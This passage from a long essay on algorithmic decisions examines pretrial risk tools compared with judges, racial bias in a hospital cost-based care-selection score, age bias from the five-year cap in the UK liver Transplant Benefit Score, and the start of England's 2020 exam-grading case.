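The results from Kleinberg and colleagues and from the Dane County trial can both be right because they concern different comparisons, though a reader could take the first to show that algorithms beat judges and the second to show that they don't.

Kleinberg and colleagues fitted a flexible model to a very large number of cases from the city where they tested it, whereas the PSA is a fixed formula with nine inputs. In Dane County, the PSA seems to have been rather weak at distinguishing risky defendants from safe ones.

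The New York simulation also matched the algorithm to the judges on either jailing or crime, so it tested only how well the algorithm ranked defendants by risk. Angelova and colleagues isolated ranking quality too, by using each judge's own release rate. The Dane County comparison used the PSA's own threshold. Raising that threshold until the PSA recommended cash bail in 25 percent of cases might or might not have removed most of its disadvantage. The PSA's extra severity did not catch significantly more misconduct, which suggests that its ranking may also be poor.

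The decisions also had different effects. A defendant in jail can't choose to miss court, so the New York simulation could count each detention of someone who would have done so as a missed court date prevented. In Dane County, some defendants pay their cash bail and go home, and a few with signature bonds stay in jail because another authority wants them. Ben-Michael and colleagues count cash bail as the right decision for anyone who would have misbehaved on a signature bond, even if he would have misbehaved on cash bail too. They acknowledge this limitation. If only 5 percent of defendants respond to cash bail, "accuracy" measured this way is a fairly poor proxy for what the county wanted from its bail decisions.

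Ben-Michael and colleagues describe a trial in which the same judge decided cases with and without the PSA. In a city where one judge in ten beats the algorithm and the others don't, the result of such a trial would depend on which judge took part. The researchers' data cover only about 40 percent of the cases enrolled, and they present the results as an illustration of their method.

In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, Dyevre (2026) distinguishes how algorithms compare with judges from how they affect judges. He concludes that their effect on pretrial and sentencing decisions has so far been modest at most. A court that uses a model to advise judges should expect results closer to those in Dane County than to those in the simulation.

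### Why tools in use fall short of research models

Some algorithms in use have been no more accurate than the judges they were supposed to correct, and some have produced discriminatory results. Ludwig and Mullainathan, who also worked on the New York simulation, blame the people who build and deploy the tools. They argue that algorithms are fragile because a few bad design choices can ruin one, while critics often conclude that justice is too complex for a formula.

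Two of these choices concern what the data leave out. Judges have goals that the recorded outcomes don't represent, and a builder who ignores those goals gets omitted-payoff bias. Judges also have information that the recorded features don't include, and a builder who ignores this is likely to be misled by selective labels. The builder also has to anticipate how judges will respond to the output, since they make the final decision. In Kentucky, for example, a sentence of advice changed thousands of bail decisions even though the risk levels stayed the same.

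Builders often skip this work because nobody requires it. Ludwig and Mullainathan write that existing regulation gives weak incentives to those who build or buy algorithms and has little power to police their choices. A county that buys a risk tool can't easily tell whether the developer dealt with selective labels, and the defendants harmed by a bad tool have no say in the purchase.

Building a prediction tool carefully is expensive. New York City spent five years and $2.7 million on one for its 200 or so judges, according to *Algorithm Helps New York Decide Who Goes Free Before Trial*, from the Mayor's Office of Criminal Justice. Preliminary data suggested that the tool's recommendations matched defendants' likelihood of returning to court. That is encouraging evidence about its predictions, but it doesn't show that judges decided better with the tool than without it. Ludwig and Mullainathan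 have a stake in this kind of project, since they acknowledge support that the University of Chicago Crime Lab received to build New York's algorithm.

They have good reason to say that an algorithm's faults are easier to diagnose and fix than a judge's. A county can quickly lower a threshold, but nobody knows how to make the weaker judges in Angelova and colleagues' city ignore a violent case from the day before. Still, a better-built algorithm would not have solved every problem in Dane County. If cash bail changes the behaviour of only one defendant in twenty, even a perfect risk model could prevent very little misconduct by advising judges when to set it.

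## Hospital care programmes: medical cost used to measure need

Even when a model predicts its target accurately, using it to allocate help can favour the wrong people if the target is a poor proxy for need. This happened in US hospitals that used a commercial score to choose patients for extra care.

Many American health systems run high-risk care management programmes for patients with complex needs, such as somebody with diabetes, heart failure and depression who sees a different doctor about each. The programmes pay for dedicated nurses and extra appointments, and staff try to coordinate each patient's care. Places are scarce because the staff are expensive, so hospitals buy software to find the patients who would benefit most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) cites industry estimates that health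 systems and insurers apply such tools to roughly 200 million people a year.

The benefit of a programme is hard to predict because it is the difference between how a patient would do with the programme and how the same patient would do without it, and nobody can observe both. Developers therefore assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit the most. They usually measure need by the total cost of a patient's care over the coming year. Obermeyer and colleagues tested whether cost was a good measure of need.

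### Sicker patients with the same score

Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identifies the product as Impact Pro, sold by Optum, a division of the insurance group UnitedHealth. The model's features came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and detailed costs. The developers left race out of the features.

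Obermeyer and colleagues studied a large academic hospital that used the score. Their main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients between 2013 and 2015, covering about 100,000 patient-years. All were insured, 71 percent commercially and the rest through Medicare, the federal programme mainly for older people. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the score for its programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who saw extra information about each patient and considered whether to enrol them.

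Mullainathan (2021), one of the researchers, later explained in a talk that patients with the same score get the same treatment, so they should have the same needs whatever their skin colour. To test this, the team counted each patient's active chronic conditions in the year the score was supposed to predict. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 conditions, 26 percent more than white patients, who had 3.8.

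The patients' medical records also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. The gap in blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg. Based on earlier trials, a gap of that size would be associated with a 7.6 percent difference in death rates. The gap in long-term blood sugar implied a 30 percent difference in death rates.

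Obermeyer and colleagues estimated how many programme places the gap affected by simulating a score without it. They replaced white patients above the threshold with Black patients below it who had more chronic conditions, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, this raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

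The second figure is better read as a measure of the gap than as a forecast of what a better score would achieve. The procedure only replaces white patients with Black ones, so a very sick white patient below the threshold stays out of the programme. It also uses the conditions patients turned out to have, which nobody knows when the software calculates the score.

### Accurate about cost, wrong about need

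The model's cost predictions were about right for both Black and white patients, so it showed little racial bias as a forecast of costs. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. In the top 5 percent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

The error was to use medical cost as a measure of need. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year on average. Among patients with the same illnesses, the difference was still $1,144. Black patients had lower costs for hospital surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, which is roughly what one would expect if illness often went untreated until it became urgent.

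Lack of insurance can't explain this, since everyone in the sample was insured. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty plays a part, because poorer patients may lack transport or be unable to leave work or children. They also suggest that relations between Black patients and their doctors may matter, citing a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor. Patients took up significantly more of the recommended preventive care when the doctor was Black.

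Black patients at this hospital had, on average, 58 percent more active chronic conditions than white patients (1.90 against 1.20), but cost only 12 percent more ($8,442 a year against $7,540). Because they cost more, the hospital might have thought its spending already reflected their greater needs.

An invented example shows how accurate predictions can produce this result. Ruth and Marie are equally ill, and both have diabetes, high blood pressure and early kidney disease. Ruth has a car and paid sick leave, so she sees her specialists regularly. Her care costs $9,000 a year, or $3,000 for each condition. Marie takes two buses to the clinic and loses a day's pay each time, so she skips many appointments. Her care costs $6,000 a year, or $2,000 per condition.

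The model predicts that each woman's care will cost the same next year as last year, and both predictions are correct. If the hospital offers its programme to everyone with a predicted cost above $7,000, Ruth gets a nurse and Marie doesn't. Marie would qualify only if she developed a fourth condition.

More generally, suppose that a patient's cost is k × H, where H is the number of conditions and k is the spending on each. Patients with the same predicted cost R then have R/k conditions, so those with a lower k are sicker. At a predicted cost of $12,000, a patient like Ruth has four conditions and a patient like Marie has six. Better prediction can't remove this difference, because the predictions in this example are already perfect. Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus, in an essay reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, make the underlying point that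 treatment people can't get is, by definition, cheaper.

In *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) argue that this kind of bias is distinct from others and harder to detect. As with the re-arrest model, testing on more of the same data would not reveal the fault, so detecting it requires a separate measure of health. Obermeyer and colleagues had one because they could link the scores to medical records, which outside researchers can rarely do with a commercial product.

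Coston and colleagues call this kind of comparison a test of convergent validity, and they repeat a warning that the second measure may share the faults of the first. That could be true here, because a chronic condition is recorded only if a doctor has diagnosed it, so a patient who stays away from clinics will have fewer diagnoses as well as lower bills. If Black patients go undiagnosed more often, the true gap is larger than the recorded 4.8 against 3.8. In *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017) had already warned that health data measure both the features and the target imperfectly, and that models can magnify errors in their training data.

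### Three possible targets

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models of their own on the hospital's data. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The researchers trained all three the same way on two-thirds of the data, without using race, and tested them on the remaining third. The table shows what share of each outcome fell among the patients in each model's top 3 percent.

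| Target | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model predicts its own target better than the others do, but the differences are modest. A hospital that switched from total cost to chronic conditions would select patients with somewhat lower total costs, more illness and almost the same avoidable costs. The proportion of selected patients who are Black would nearly double. Obermeyer and colleagues say that a developer could justify any of the three targets as a measure of who is likely to benefit. The models' overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much the choice of target matters to patients.

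### Whose objective cost was

Insurers have reason to predict cost because they have to cover next year's bills. Many hospitals now share that interest because, according to the Star Tribune, newer contracts with insurers pass financial risk to them. All the patients in the study were under such contracts. When Marie skips an appointment, her hospital's costs fall, and a cost target does not show that anything has gone wrong.

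The target also covers only one year, even shorter than the five years used to allocate livers in the UK. If Marie's kidneys fail in ten years, next year's costs will not include her dialysis, and another insurer may be paying for it by the time she needs it.

UnitedHealth replied that the researchers had confirmed that its cost model was highly predictive of cost, "which is what it was designed to do". The model did predict cost well, but hospitals were using its predictions to decide who needed help.

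One reason to select patients by predicted cost is that the programmes are partly meant to save money, and the patients with the highest future costs may offer the largest savings. Another is that claims data record costs for every insured patient, whereas no single, precise measure of health exists. Optum's choice of cost was also normal. The Society of Actuaries judged the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost, and non-profit hospitals, academics and government agencies have built similar tools.

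A payer can accept the reply from Obermeyer and colleagues and still aim to save money. Care management works mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, and it increases spending on primary care and help at home. A payer who wants savings should therefore look for avoidable costs. The top group chosen by the avoidable-cost model accounted for 21.5 percent of these costs, compared with 18.7 percent for the total-cost model. Total cost thus seems to have been the wrong target even for the payer, and replacing it with avoidable cost would also have raised the Black share of the top group by half.

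The choice between avoidable cost and chronic conditions is harder because the interests of payers and patients conflict. The model trained on avoidable cost finds 3.3 percentage points more of the avoidable costs than the model trained on chronic conditions, but 1.8 points less of the chronic illness. A payer may reasonably prefer the avoidable-cost model, while a patient may prefer the other.

However, none of the three targets measures how much a patient would benefit from extra care. Rode and Leida (2020), in *Testing Milliman Advanced Risk Adjuster models for racial bias*, advise users of such scores to ask whether a patient has several conditions or one very severe one, such as haemophilia, and whether someone is already managing them. An extra nurse may not be able to do much for a patient who is very ill and expensive to treat.

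### What the doctors did with the score

Optum also called the researchers' conclusion "misleading", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. The company said hospitals were supposed to combine the cost model with other information, including "most importantly, the doctor's expertise".

Obermeyer and colleagues checked how much the doctors' judgement had changed who was enrolled. Patients in the programme made up 1.3 percent of the sample, and 19.2 percent of them were Black. If the hospital had instead drawn the same number of patients at random from each percentile of the score, 18.3 percent would have been Black. The researchers credit the doctors with correcting a small part of the bias, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.83). Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each percentile would have raised the Black share to 26.9 percent,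 and choosing them overall, ignoring the cost score, would have raised it to 29.2 percent.

The patients the doctors chose were not noticeably sicker than randomly drawn patients either. They accounted for 3.3 percent of all active chronic conditions in the sample, compared with 3.4 percent under the random draw and 6.4 percent if the hospital had picked the patients with the worst predicted health within each percentile. This resembles the result for the bail judges, most of whose overrides were no better than random.

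Doctors were only partly responsible for this, because enrolment also depended on administrative matters, such as which practice a patient attended and whether the patient lived in a nursing home. Some doctors may also have chosen patients who seemed likely to keep in touch with a nurse, a sensible criterion that a count of conditions would miss. But Optum's defence depends on doctors making up for what the cost model leaves out, and at this hospital they mostly didn't.

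### Changing the target, or changing the features

Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on a national dataset of 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and found the same problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients.

The researchers and the company then changed the algorithm's target from future cost to an index that combined predictions of health and cost, keeping the sample, features and training process the same. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84 percent. Some of this improvement was to be expected, because the new target included health and the test counted health conditions. Still, the company could remove most of the measured gap without new patient data or a new kind of model. Obermeyer and colleagues kept working with the company, unpaid, to bring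 improved targets into a future version of the product.

Rode and Leida report that another score showed no such gap, even though its target was also cost. They work for the actuarial firm Milliman and were testing its models. They scored Medicare patients using claims from 2016 and counted the patients' chronic conditions in 2017. They matched Black and white patients by age, with 135,247 people in each group. In the top 3 percent of scores from one of the models, white patients had an average of 21.7 chronic conditions and Black patients had 21.5.

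They suggest the choice of features may explain the result. Milliman's models leave out a patient's past costs and make little use of procedure records, so low past spending does not directly lower the score. The models also take account of where a doctor made a diagnosis, since a patient diagnosed in an emergency department may be at greater risk than one diagnosed at a planned visit.

The example of Ruth and Marie shows why this could work. A model given only their diagnoses would have to predict the same cost for both women, perhaps the average of $7,500, and both would then get a nurse. The prediction would be wrong for both women, but that error would improve the selection of patients.

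Milliman's data are not a strong test of this explanation, though. In the age-matched sample, Black patients cost more than white patients in 2017, at $978 a month against $915, with almost the same number of recorded conditions (9.4 against 9.3). At the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, Black patients cost less than white patients with the same number of conditions, and this gap caused the problem. Because the gap doesn't appear in Milliman's data, they can't show that a model copes with it. Rode and Leida also had no laboratory results, and they acknowledge that their method misses undiagnosed illnesses.

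### What regulators have asked for

New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth in October 2019, within days of the study's publication, asking it either to show that the algorithm did not discriminate or to stop using it.

In 2024, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a federal rule that forbids the health organisations it covers to discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through their use of patient care decision support tools. This prohibition appears in the Code of Federal Regulations under *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*. The law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care Decision Support Tools* that these tools include paper flowcharts as well as software, and tools that make recommendations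 about care and disease management. The rule therefore probably covers scores used to select patients for care programmes.

Hospitals had to comply by 1 May 2025. According to the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage*, it was less clear by then whether HHS meant to enforce the rule, because the department had changed its priorities, reorganised and taken down some of its online guidance. HHS (2026) announced in June that a federal court had vacated the rule's gender-identity provisions but that its core protections remained in effect.

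The rule is also better suited to finding a suspicious input than a bad target. Hospitals must make ongoing reasonable efforts to identify tools whose input variables measure race, sex, age or another protected characteristic, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination. This duty would cover Impact Pro only because it used age and sex. A hospital checking the inputs for racial bias would find that the developers had left race out. To discover that the score missed sicker Black patients, it would have to compare the scores with its patients' health, as Obermeyer and colleagues did.

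## Liver transplants in the UK: benefit counted over five years only

The score that ranks British patients for a donor liver is based on the extra life each patient would gain from the organ. This is a much better target than predicted cost, which was a poor stand-in for what patients needed from a care programme. However, the score counts that gain over only five years, which puts younger patients at a disadvantage.

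The UK has fewer donor livers than patients who need them, so someone has to rank the patients. At the end of March 2025, 584 adults were on the active waiting list, according to *Novel life-saving liver procedure recommended, potentially enabling hundreds more transplants*, a press release from NICE, which issues guidance to the NHS in England. A liver also has to reach its recipient within hours, so doctors don't have time to meet to discuss each one.

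### From local lists to a national score

Before 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), the public body that allocates donor organs, offered livers to transplant centres according to the zone where the donor died, and each centre chose among its own patients by estimated need (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, 2024, *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*). Doctors estimated need with a formula called UKELD, which uses a few blood results to measure how badly the liver is failing. A patient with chronic liver disease normally needs a UKELD score of at least 49 to join the waiting list.

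The National Liver Offering Scheme replaced this system on 20 March 2018 for livers donated after brain death. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's rules for the scheme, *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), a working group started comparing possible systems in November 2013. It was looking for the one with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined the list. A year later, the group recommended ranking patients by how much they would benefit.

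The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, describes benefit as a mix of two simpler goals, need and utility. Allocating by need gives the liver to whoever would die soonest without it, while allocating by utility gives it to whoever would live longest with it. Allocating by benefit gives it to the person whose life it would extend the most. In this invented example, doctors know exactly how long three patients would live with and without the transplant.

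| Patient | Years without a transplant | Years with one | Years gained | Gained within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alan | 0.5 | 6 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Beth | 4 | 22 | 18 | 1 |
| Carol | 1 | 20 | 19 | 4 |

Alan ranks first by need, Beth by utility and Carol by benefit. But all three would live at least five years with a transplant, so if benefit is counted over only the next five years, the patient with the least time to live without one gains the most. That patient is Alan, who also ranks first by need.

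The scheme's Transplant Benefit Score is a patient's predicted survival in days with the liver on offer, minus the same patient's predicted survival without a transplant, both counted over five years. A recipient who lives the full five years adds 1,826 days to the calculation, whether she dies a week later or forty years later.

Statisticians at NHS Blood and Transplant estimated both halves from UK records. The original version used 4,827 people who joined the waiting list between 2006 and 2012 and 3,484 transplants from the same years, according to the organisation's 2021 methods paper, *National Liver Offering Scheme*. The score originally used 28 facts about the patient and the donor, but under the rules of October 2025 it uses 22. Sixteen describe the patient, such as age, blood results and whether the kidneys need support, and six describe the donor or the match, such as the donor's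 age and cause of death.

Predicting survival without a transplant raises the selective labels problem from the bail studies. Once a patient receives a liver, nobody can observe how long he would have lived without it. Doctors generally chose patients who were close to death, so the records of those left waiting make waiting look safer than it is. The statisticians corrected for this by giving extra weight to patients who resembled the recipients but were still on the list. If three similar patients reached the same stage of illness and two of them got livers, the one still waiting would count as three. The correction works as long as the records include whatever made the doctors choose the other two.

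### Younger and older patients with the same disease

In a 2024 study, Attia and colleagues examined how the score treats age. They took ages and blood results from people assessed at the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh between 2002 and 2023, used synthetic data for the other inputs, and modelled scores for 1,808 patients ill enough to qualify for the waiting list. Seven patient organisations later quoted the study in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), their joint response to an official review of the scheme. PSC Support is a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease often diagnosed in people's twenties or thirties.

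The patients aged 25 to 49 were as ill as those aged 60 or over by the usual measures. Both groups had a median UKELD of 56. They also had the same medians on two foreign severity formulas, 16 on MELD and 18 on its American successor, MELD 3.0. The scores nevertheless differed greatly. In the table below, the first two rows show the researchers' medians, and the last two extend the calculation with invented figures.

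| | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant, first five years | 861 days | 263 days |
| Survival with a transplant, first five years | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Gain within five years | 712 days | 1,336 days |
| Invented gain after the fifth year | 19 years | 8 years |
| Gain over a lifetime | about 21 years | about 12 years |

Within five years, the older group gains almost twice as much. (The median scores were 706 and 1,317. They differ slightly from the gains given here because the median of a difference is not quite the difference between two medians.) In the invented figures for the years after the fifth, younger patients live another 20 years on average with a transplant and one year without, while older patients live another eight years with a transplant and none without. When those years are counted too, the younger group gains far more.

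The reversal doesn't depend much on the invented numbers. At five years, the older group leads by 624 days, or about 1.7 years. A younger patient gains more overall if a transplant adds more than 1.7 years of extra life after the fifth year compared with what it adds for an older patient. Given the age difference, that seems very likely for most pairs, though not for a young patient whose disease is likely to return in the new liver.

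Predicted survival without a transplant accounts for 96 percent of the older group's lead. The two groups differ by 598 days on that prediction, but by only 26 days in predicted survival with a transplant. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, explain that around 85 percent of recipients survive for five years, so the model predicts about 4.5 years for most kinds of patient. Because this prediction varies so little, it has little effect on how patients are ranked. The score therefore mostly measures need, even though its supporters had presented the modelling of survival after a transplant as the main reason for adopting it.

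The effect on priority is severe for some patients. Attia and colleagues found that an older patient could reach a score likely to bring an offer with a UKELD below 49, which indicates disease too mild to qualify for a transplant. Many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60, which indicates highly urgent disease.

There is still a reasonable argument for treating the older patient first. The score compares having a transplant now with never having one, but a patient who misses out today usually stays on the list. If a younger patient can survive for 861 days without a transplant and an older one for 263, giving the older patient this liver and the younger patient a later one may save both. The argument is weaker when more urgent patients keep joining the list, because the younger patient may be passed over for each of them until her own liver is close to failing. Waiting also causes harm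 that a survival score doesn't measure. One patient, who was 39 at transplant, told the charities about waiting over three years and becoming too ill to work by the second.

### Why the designers stopped at five years

The developers chose five years because data were not readily available for a longer period. In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group warned them in an official consultation that the cap "underestimates the gain in life years" for younger patients. The group also objected that the model gave no weight to how a long wait affects a young person's career and chances of having a family. Narayanan and colleagues say it is unclear why the developers did not act on these concerns, and suggest the developers may not have realised how large the cap's effect would be.

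The five-year cap gives any later years of life no value, although the missing data only make those years uncertain. The developers could have used a rough estimate of survival after the fifth year, perhaps from general death rates adjusted for transplant recipients. The size of its error would have been unknown, but probably smaller than the error from counting those years as zero.

The shortage of data also eased with time, at least for transplant recipients. The statisticians first extracted the transplant records in 2014, when the earliest recipients had been followed for at most about eight years. When they extracted them again for an update in April 2021, some recipients could have had fifteen years of follow-up, but the statisticians still counted only five. For people on the waiting list, data are scarce beyond two years, because few wait longer than that before they die, leave the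 list or get a liver. Even a five-year prediction without a transplant therefore has little direct evidence for its later years.

Narayanan, Wang, Kapoor and Barocas had already described this kind of error in *Against Predictive Optimization*. They argue that using predictions to make decisions about people has recurring flaws, and that institutions should reject the practice in many cases. One flaw is a mismatch between a model's target and the "construct", their word for what people actually want to predict. In the liver scheme, the target is survival within five years and the construct is survival. Narayanan and colleagues add that NHSBT's public material prominently listed the score's features, as if that were the way to check an algorithm for unfairness. A reader of that list would learn that the score uses age, but not that it ignores survival beyond five years.

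They don't conclude that the NHS should abandon the algorithm. Livers are scarce, every patient has a claim to one, and they think health outcomes are probably easier to predict than crime. They suggest three possible remedies for the age bias. NHSBT could collect better data, require the ages of recipients to match a distribution that society considers fair and optimise within that limit, or remove age from the algorithm's inputs. They dislike the last option but think it might be easier to defend in public.

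Removing age would make the scores of equally ill patients more alike, but the scores would still count benefit over only five years. It would also discard information about need if older people die sooner than younger people with the same blood results. Attia and colleagues are cautious about this difference because bias in the waiting-list data may have exaggerated it.

Counting benefit over a lifetime would be contentious too. It would often put a patient of 30 ahead of one of 65 who has only months to live, which many people would call discrimination against the old. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the Financial Times in 2023 that his patients found the existing bias particularly unfair because younger people were more often born with liver disease or developed it as children, while older people's disease was more often linked to drinking or other habits. Narayanan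 and colleagues take no side on whether that should count, but they object that a formula for adding up years of life makes such claims hard to include, and that the public never had a proper debate about adopting one.

### Cancer patients who seemed safe to leave waiting

An ordinary prediction error also appeared in the scheme's early years. The model predicted that a patient with liver cancer would live longer without a transplant than an otherwise identical patient without cancer. This lowered the predicted benefit of a transplant for cancer patients, so they rarely received livers through the score in its first three years.

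The statisticians had fitted separate waiting-list models for the two groups, using 3,859 patients without cancer and 660 with it. Bilirubin is a waste product that builds up as the liver fails, and its median level was 57 micromoles per litre in the patients without cancer and 21 in those with it. The cancer patients' livers were generally working better, and the danger came from their tumours. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that such differences between the groups may explain the result. Each model could look sensible on its own, and the fault appeared only when somebody ran the same imaginary patient through both.

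Another technical choice made the predictions fragile. The models adjusted for the year in which a patient joined the list, so the statisticians had to choose a year for patients who joined after the data ended. They used the earliest one. A patient who joined in 2018 was therefore treated as having joined in 2006, or in 2009 if he had cancer. When the statisticians later tried other years, the baseline survival curve changed a great deal.

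NHSBT's monitoring committee noticed that cancer patients were getting few offers, and in November 2019 NHSBT's liver advisers set up a group to examine new estimates. The group extended the waiting-list data to 2016, assigned new patients to the most recent group of years and dropped features that had no statistically significant effect. Because few people wait more than two years, it also replaced the observed baseline curve with a simulated one based on other registries and clinical knowledge. NHSBT began using updated estimates on 4 October 2022. In 2025 the patient organisations were still asking whether the change had worked.

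The model was wrong about how long patients with cancer would live, and better predictions can correct that. The age bias would remain even with perfect five-year predictions, because they ignore everything a younger patient gains afterwards.

### The evidence that the scheme saved lives

Allen and colleagues found that deaths on the waiting list fell in the scheme's first two years. The patient organisations accept that fewer people have died waiting, which is the strongest point in the scheme's favour. Attia and colleagues note that the scheme moved livers from younger to older patients and that death rates then evened out across age groups. If older patients had been dying on the list more often before 2018, some of this shift corrected an existing unfairness.

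The results of longer monitoring are less clear. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, which covers the period to September 2025, reports how many patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. The share was 10 to 11 percent in the years before the scheme and has ranged from 6 to 12 percent since. Within two years of joining, it was 12 to 14 percent before the scheme and 9 to 14 percent after. One-year survival after a transplant did not change significantly.

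A before-and-after comparison can't isolate the effect of the score, because the scheme also began sharing livers nationally and the pandemic closed several centres for a time. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that any lives saved came from a better measure of need, from national sharing, or from both. That would fit the finding that predicted survival after a transplant hardly affects the ranking, and it would mean that NHSBT could have achieved most of the improvement with a simpler score.

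Waiting-list deaths are also the measure on which a need-based ranking should do best. They don't show whether a recipient lived six years or thirty after a transplant. The scheme's designers wanted to lengthen survival from the day a patient joined the list, and it will take decades to observe that in full.

A reader's comment beneath the essay by Narayanan and colleagues summarises two replies in *The Lancet* that defend the scheme. Raj and colleagues argued that young people with cancer tend to have more stable livers and do poorly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. They also pointed to the fall in waiting-list deaths. Qu and Schmelzle responded to a proposal to use MELD instead, pointing out that MELD also has problems with cancer patients.

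The first reply gives a medical reason for making some cancer patients wait, but it doesn't explain why a model should predict that cancer prolongs life on the waiting list. If early transplants do badly in these patients, that should lower their predicted survival after a transplant.

The commenter argues that the old system also ranked patients with a statistical formula, and that the new one only has more variables. This is right about UKELD, so the case is weak evidence on whether formulas should replace doctors. The two systems differ in what they count and in how easily patients can see it. UKELD is presented only as a measure of how ill a patient is, while the Transplant Benefit Score is presented as a measure of how much life a transplant would add. That is a larger claim, and the five-year cap undermines it.

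### What doctors can still decide

The score determines only some liver offers. NHSBT first offers a liver to patients in several priority groups, including people with sudden liver failure, children with a rare liver cancer and people who need more than one organ. If the liver is suitable for splitting, NHSBT also offers part of it to children and small adults. A computer then makes a random draw, with a 90 percent chance of offering the liver to patients ranked by score and a 10 percent chance of offering it to people with "variant syndromes", such as unbearable itching. The scheme ranks this second group by waiting time because the usual measures of liver failure don't capture their illness.

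When a donor's heart has stopped, NHSBT instead offers the liver to the centre in whose zone the donor died, and the doctors there choose the recipient. In the scheme's first ninety months, UK surgeons performed 6,623 liver transplants from deceased donors. Patients ranked by the score received 2,389 of these, about 36 percent, through offers made to them by name. The count of 2,389 leaves out the weeks early in the pandemic when NHSBT let centres give livers to any urgent patient.

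When the score allocates a liver, the surgeon has 45 minutes to consider the offer and may decline it if the organ seems wrong for the patient, but can't choose another recipient. A declined liver goes to the next person on the national ranking, who may be at another hospital. Refusals are common. Sixty-nine patients had 11 or more offers in those ninety months, and one had 34.

Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis, discovered by accident that the score would decide her place. According to the Financial Times investigation that Narayanan and colleagues describe, her liver doctors knew little about the score and had no power to override it, and she had no way to appeal. When she asked the NHS how it worked, staff repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand. She learned how it treated age from an online calculator built by Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist who had studied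 the score. By changing one input at a time, she could see the bias without understanding the regression models.

Trivedi told the newspaper that patients under 45 could not score highly enough to get priority, however ill they were. NHSBT replied that this was incorrect and might worry patients unduly. It said that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score over the previous three financial years, and another 285 had received liver-only transplants by other routes.

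These figures disprove the claim that a young patient can never reach the top of the ranking. Judging whether younger patients had a fair chance of doing so would require knowing how many were waiting and how ill they were. The figures also show that about two-thirds of the younger recipients got their livers by routes that don't use the score. Some of those livers came from donors whose hearts had stopped, and PSC Support later described doctors' freedom to allocate these as a lifeline for some of its members.

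### The 2025 review

NHSBT opened a formal review of the scheme and asked patients for their views in the spring of 2025. In their joint response of 14 April, the charities asked it to reconsider the weight given to age and to count potential years of life beyond the fifth. They also asked for quality of life to affect who gets a liver, for independent experts to check the calculation, and for NHSBT to explain it openly. Within a week, 103 patients and members of the public had signed the response.

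PSC Support's *NLOS*, a statement of 29 September 2025, describes the reviewers' draft recommendations. The reviewers favoured a score based on need, which would add quality of life and other clinical factors to UKELD. Age would no longer be an unadjusted variable in the calculation. Patients would be able to appeal against their priority and use a tool to calculate their own scores, and people with certain diagnoses would receive standard extra points.

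This would probably help younger patients, because people with equally severe disease would rank closer together whatever their age. It would do this by no longer trying to maximise years of life, so a young patient would get no credit for the decades she stands to gain. That is less than the patient group asked for in 2015. One advantage is that the scheme's stated objective would match what the score had mostly been measuring. Another is that doctors can predict who will die without a transplant more reliably than who will live longest after one.

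The changes may be slow to take effect. PSC Support, citing the draft, complained that the scheme still lacked adjustments agreed more than five years earlier. The rules that took effect on 3 October 2025 still ranked patients by the Transplant Benefit Score. In December, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin*, NHSBT's newsletter for transplant staff, that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe co-wrote the study of age with Attia.

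## England's 2020 exam grades: pupils graded from their school's past results

In the summer of 2020, Ofqual, which regulates exams in England, had a sensible aim. It wanted to give each pupil the grade they would most likely have earned if the pandemic hadn't stopped them from sitting the exam. But ministers also required national results to stay close to those of earlier years. Ofqual met this requirement by predicting how many pupils in each school would get each grade in each subject. In some schools, this ruled out a grade before anyone had considered the pupils who might deserve it.

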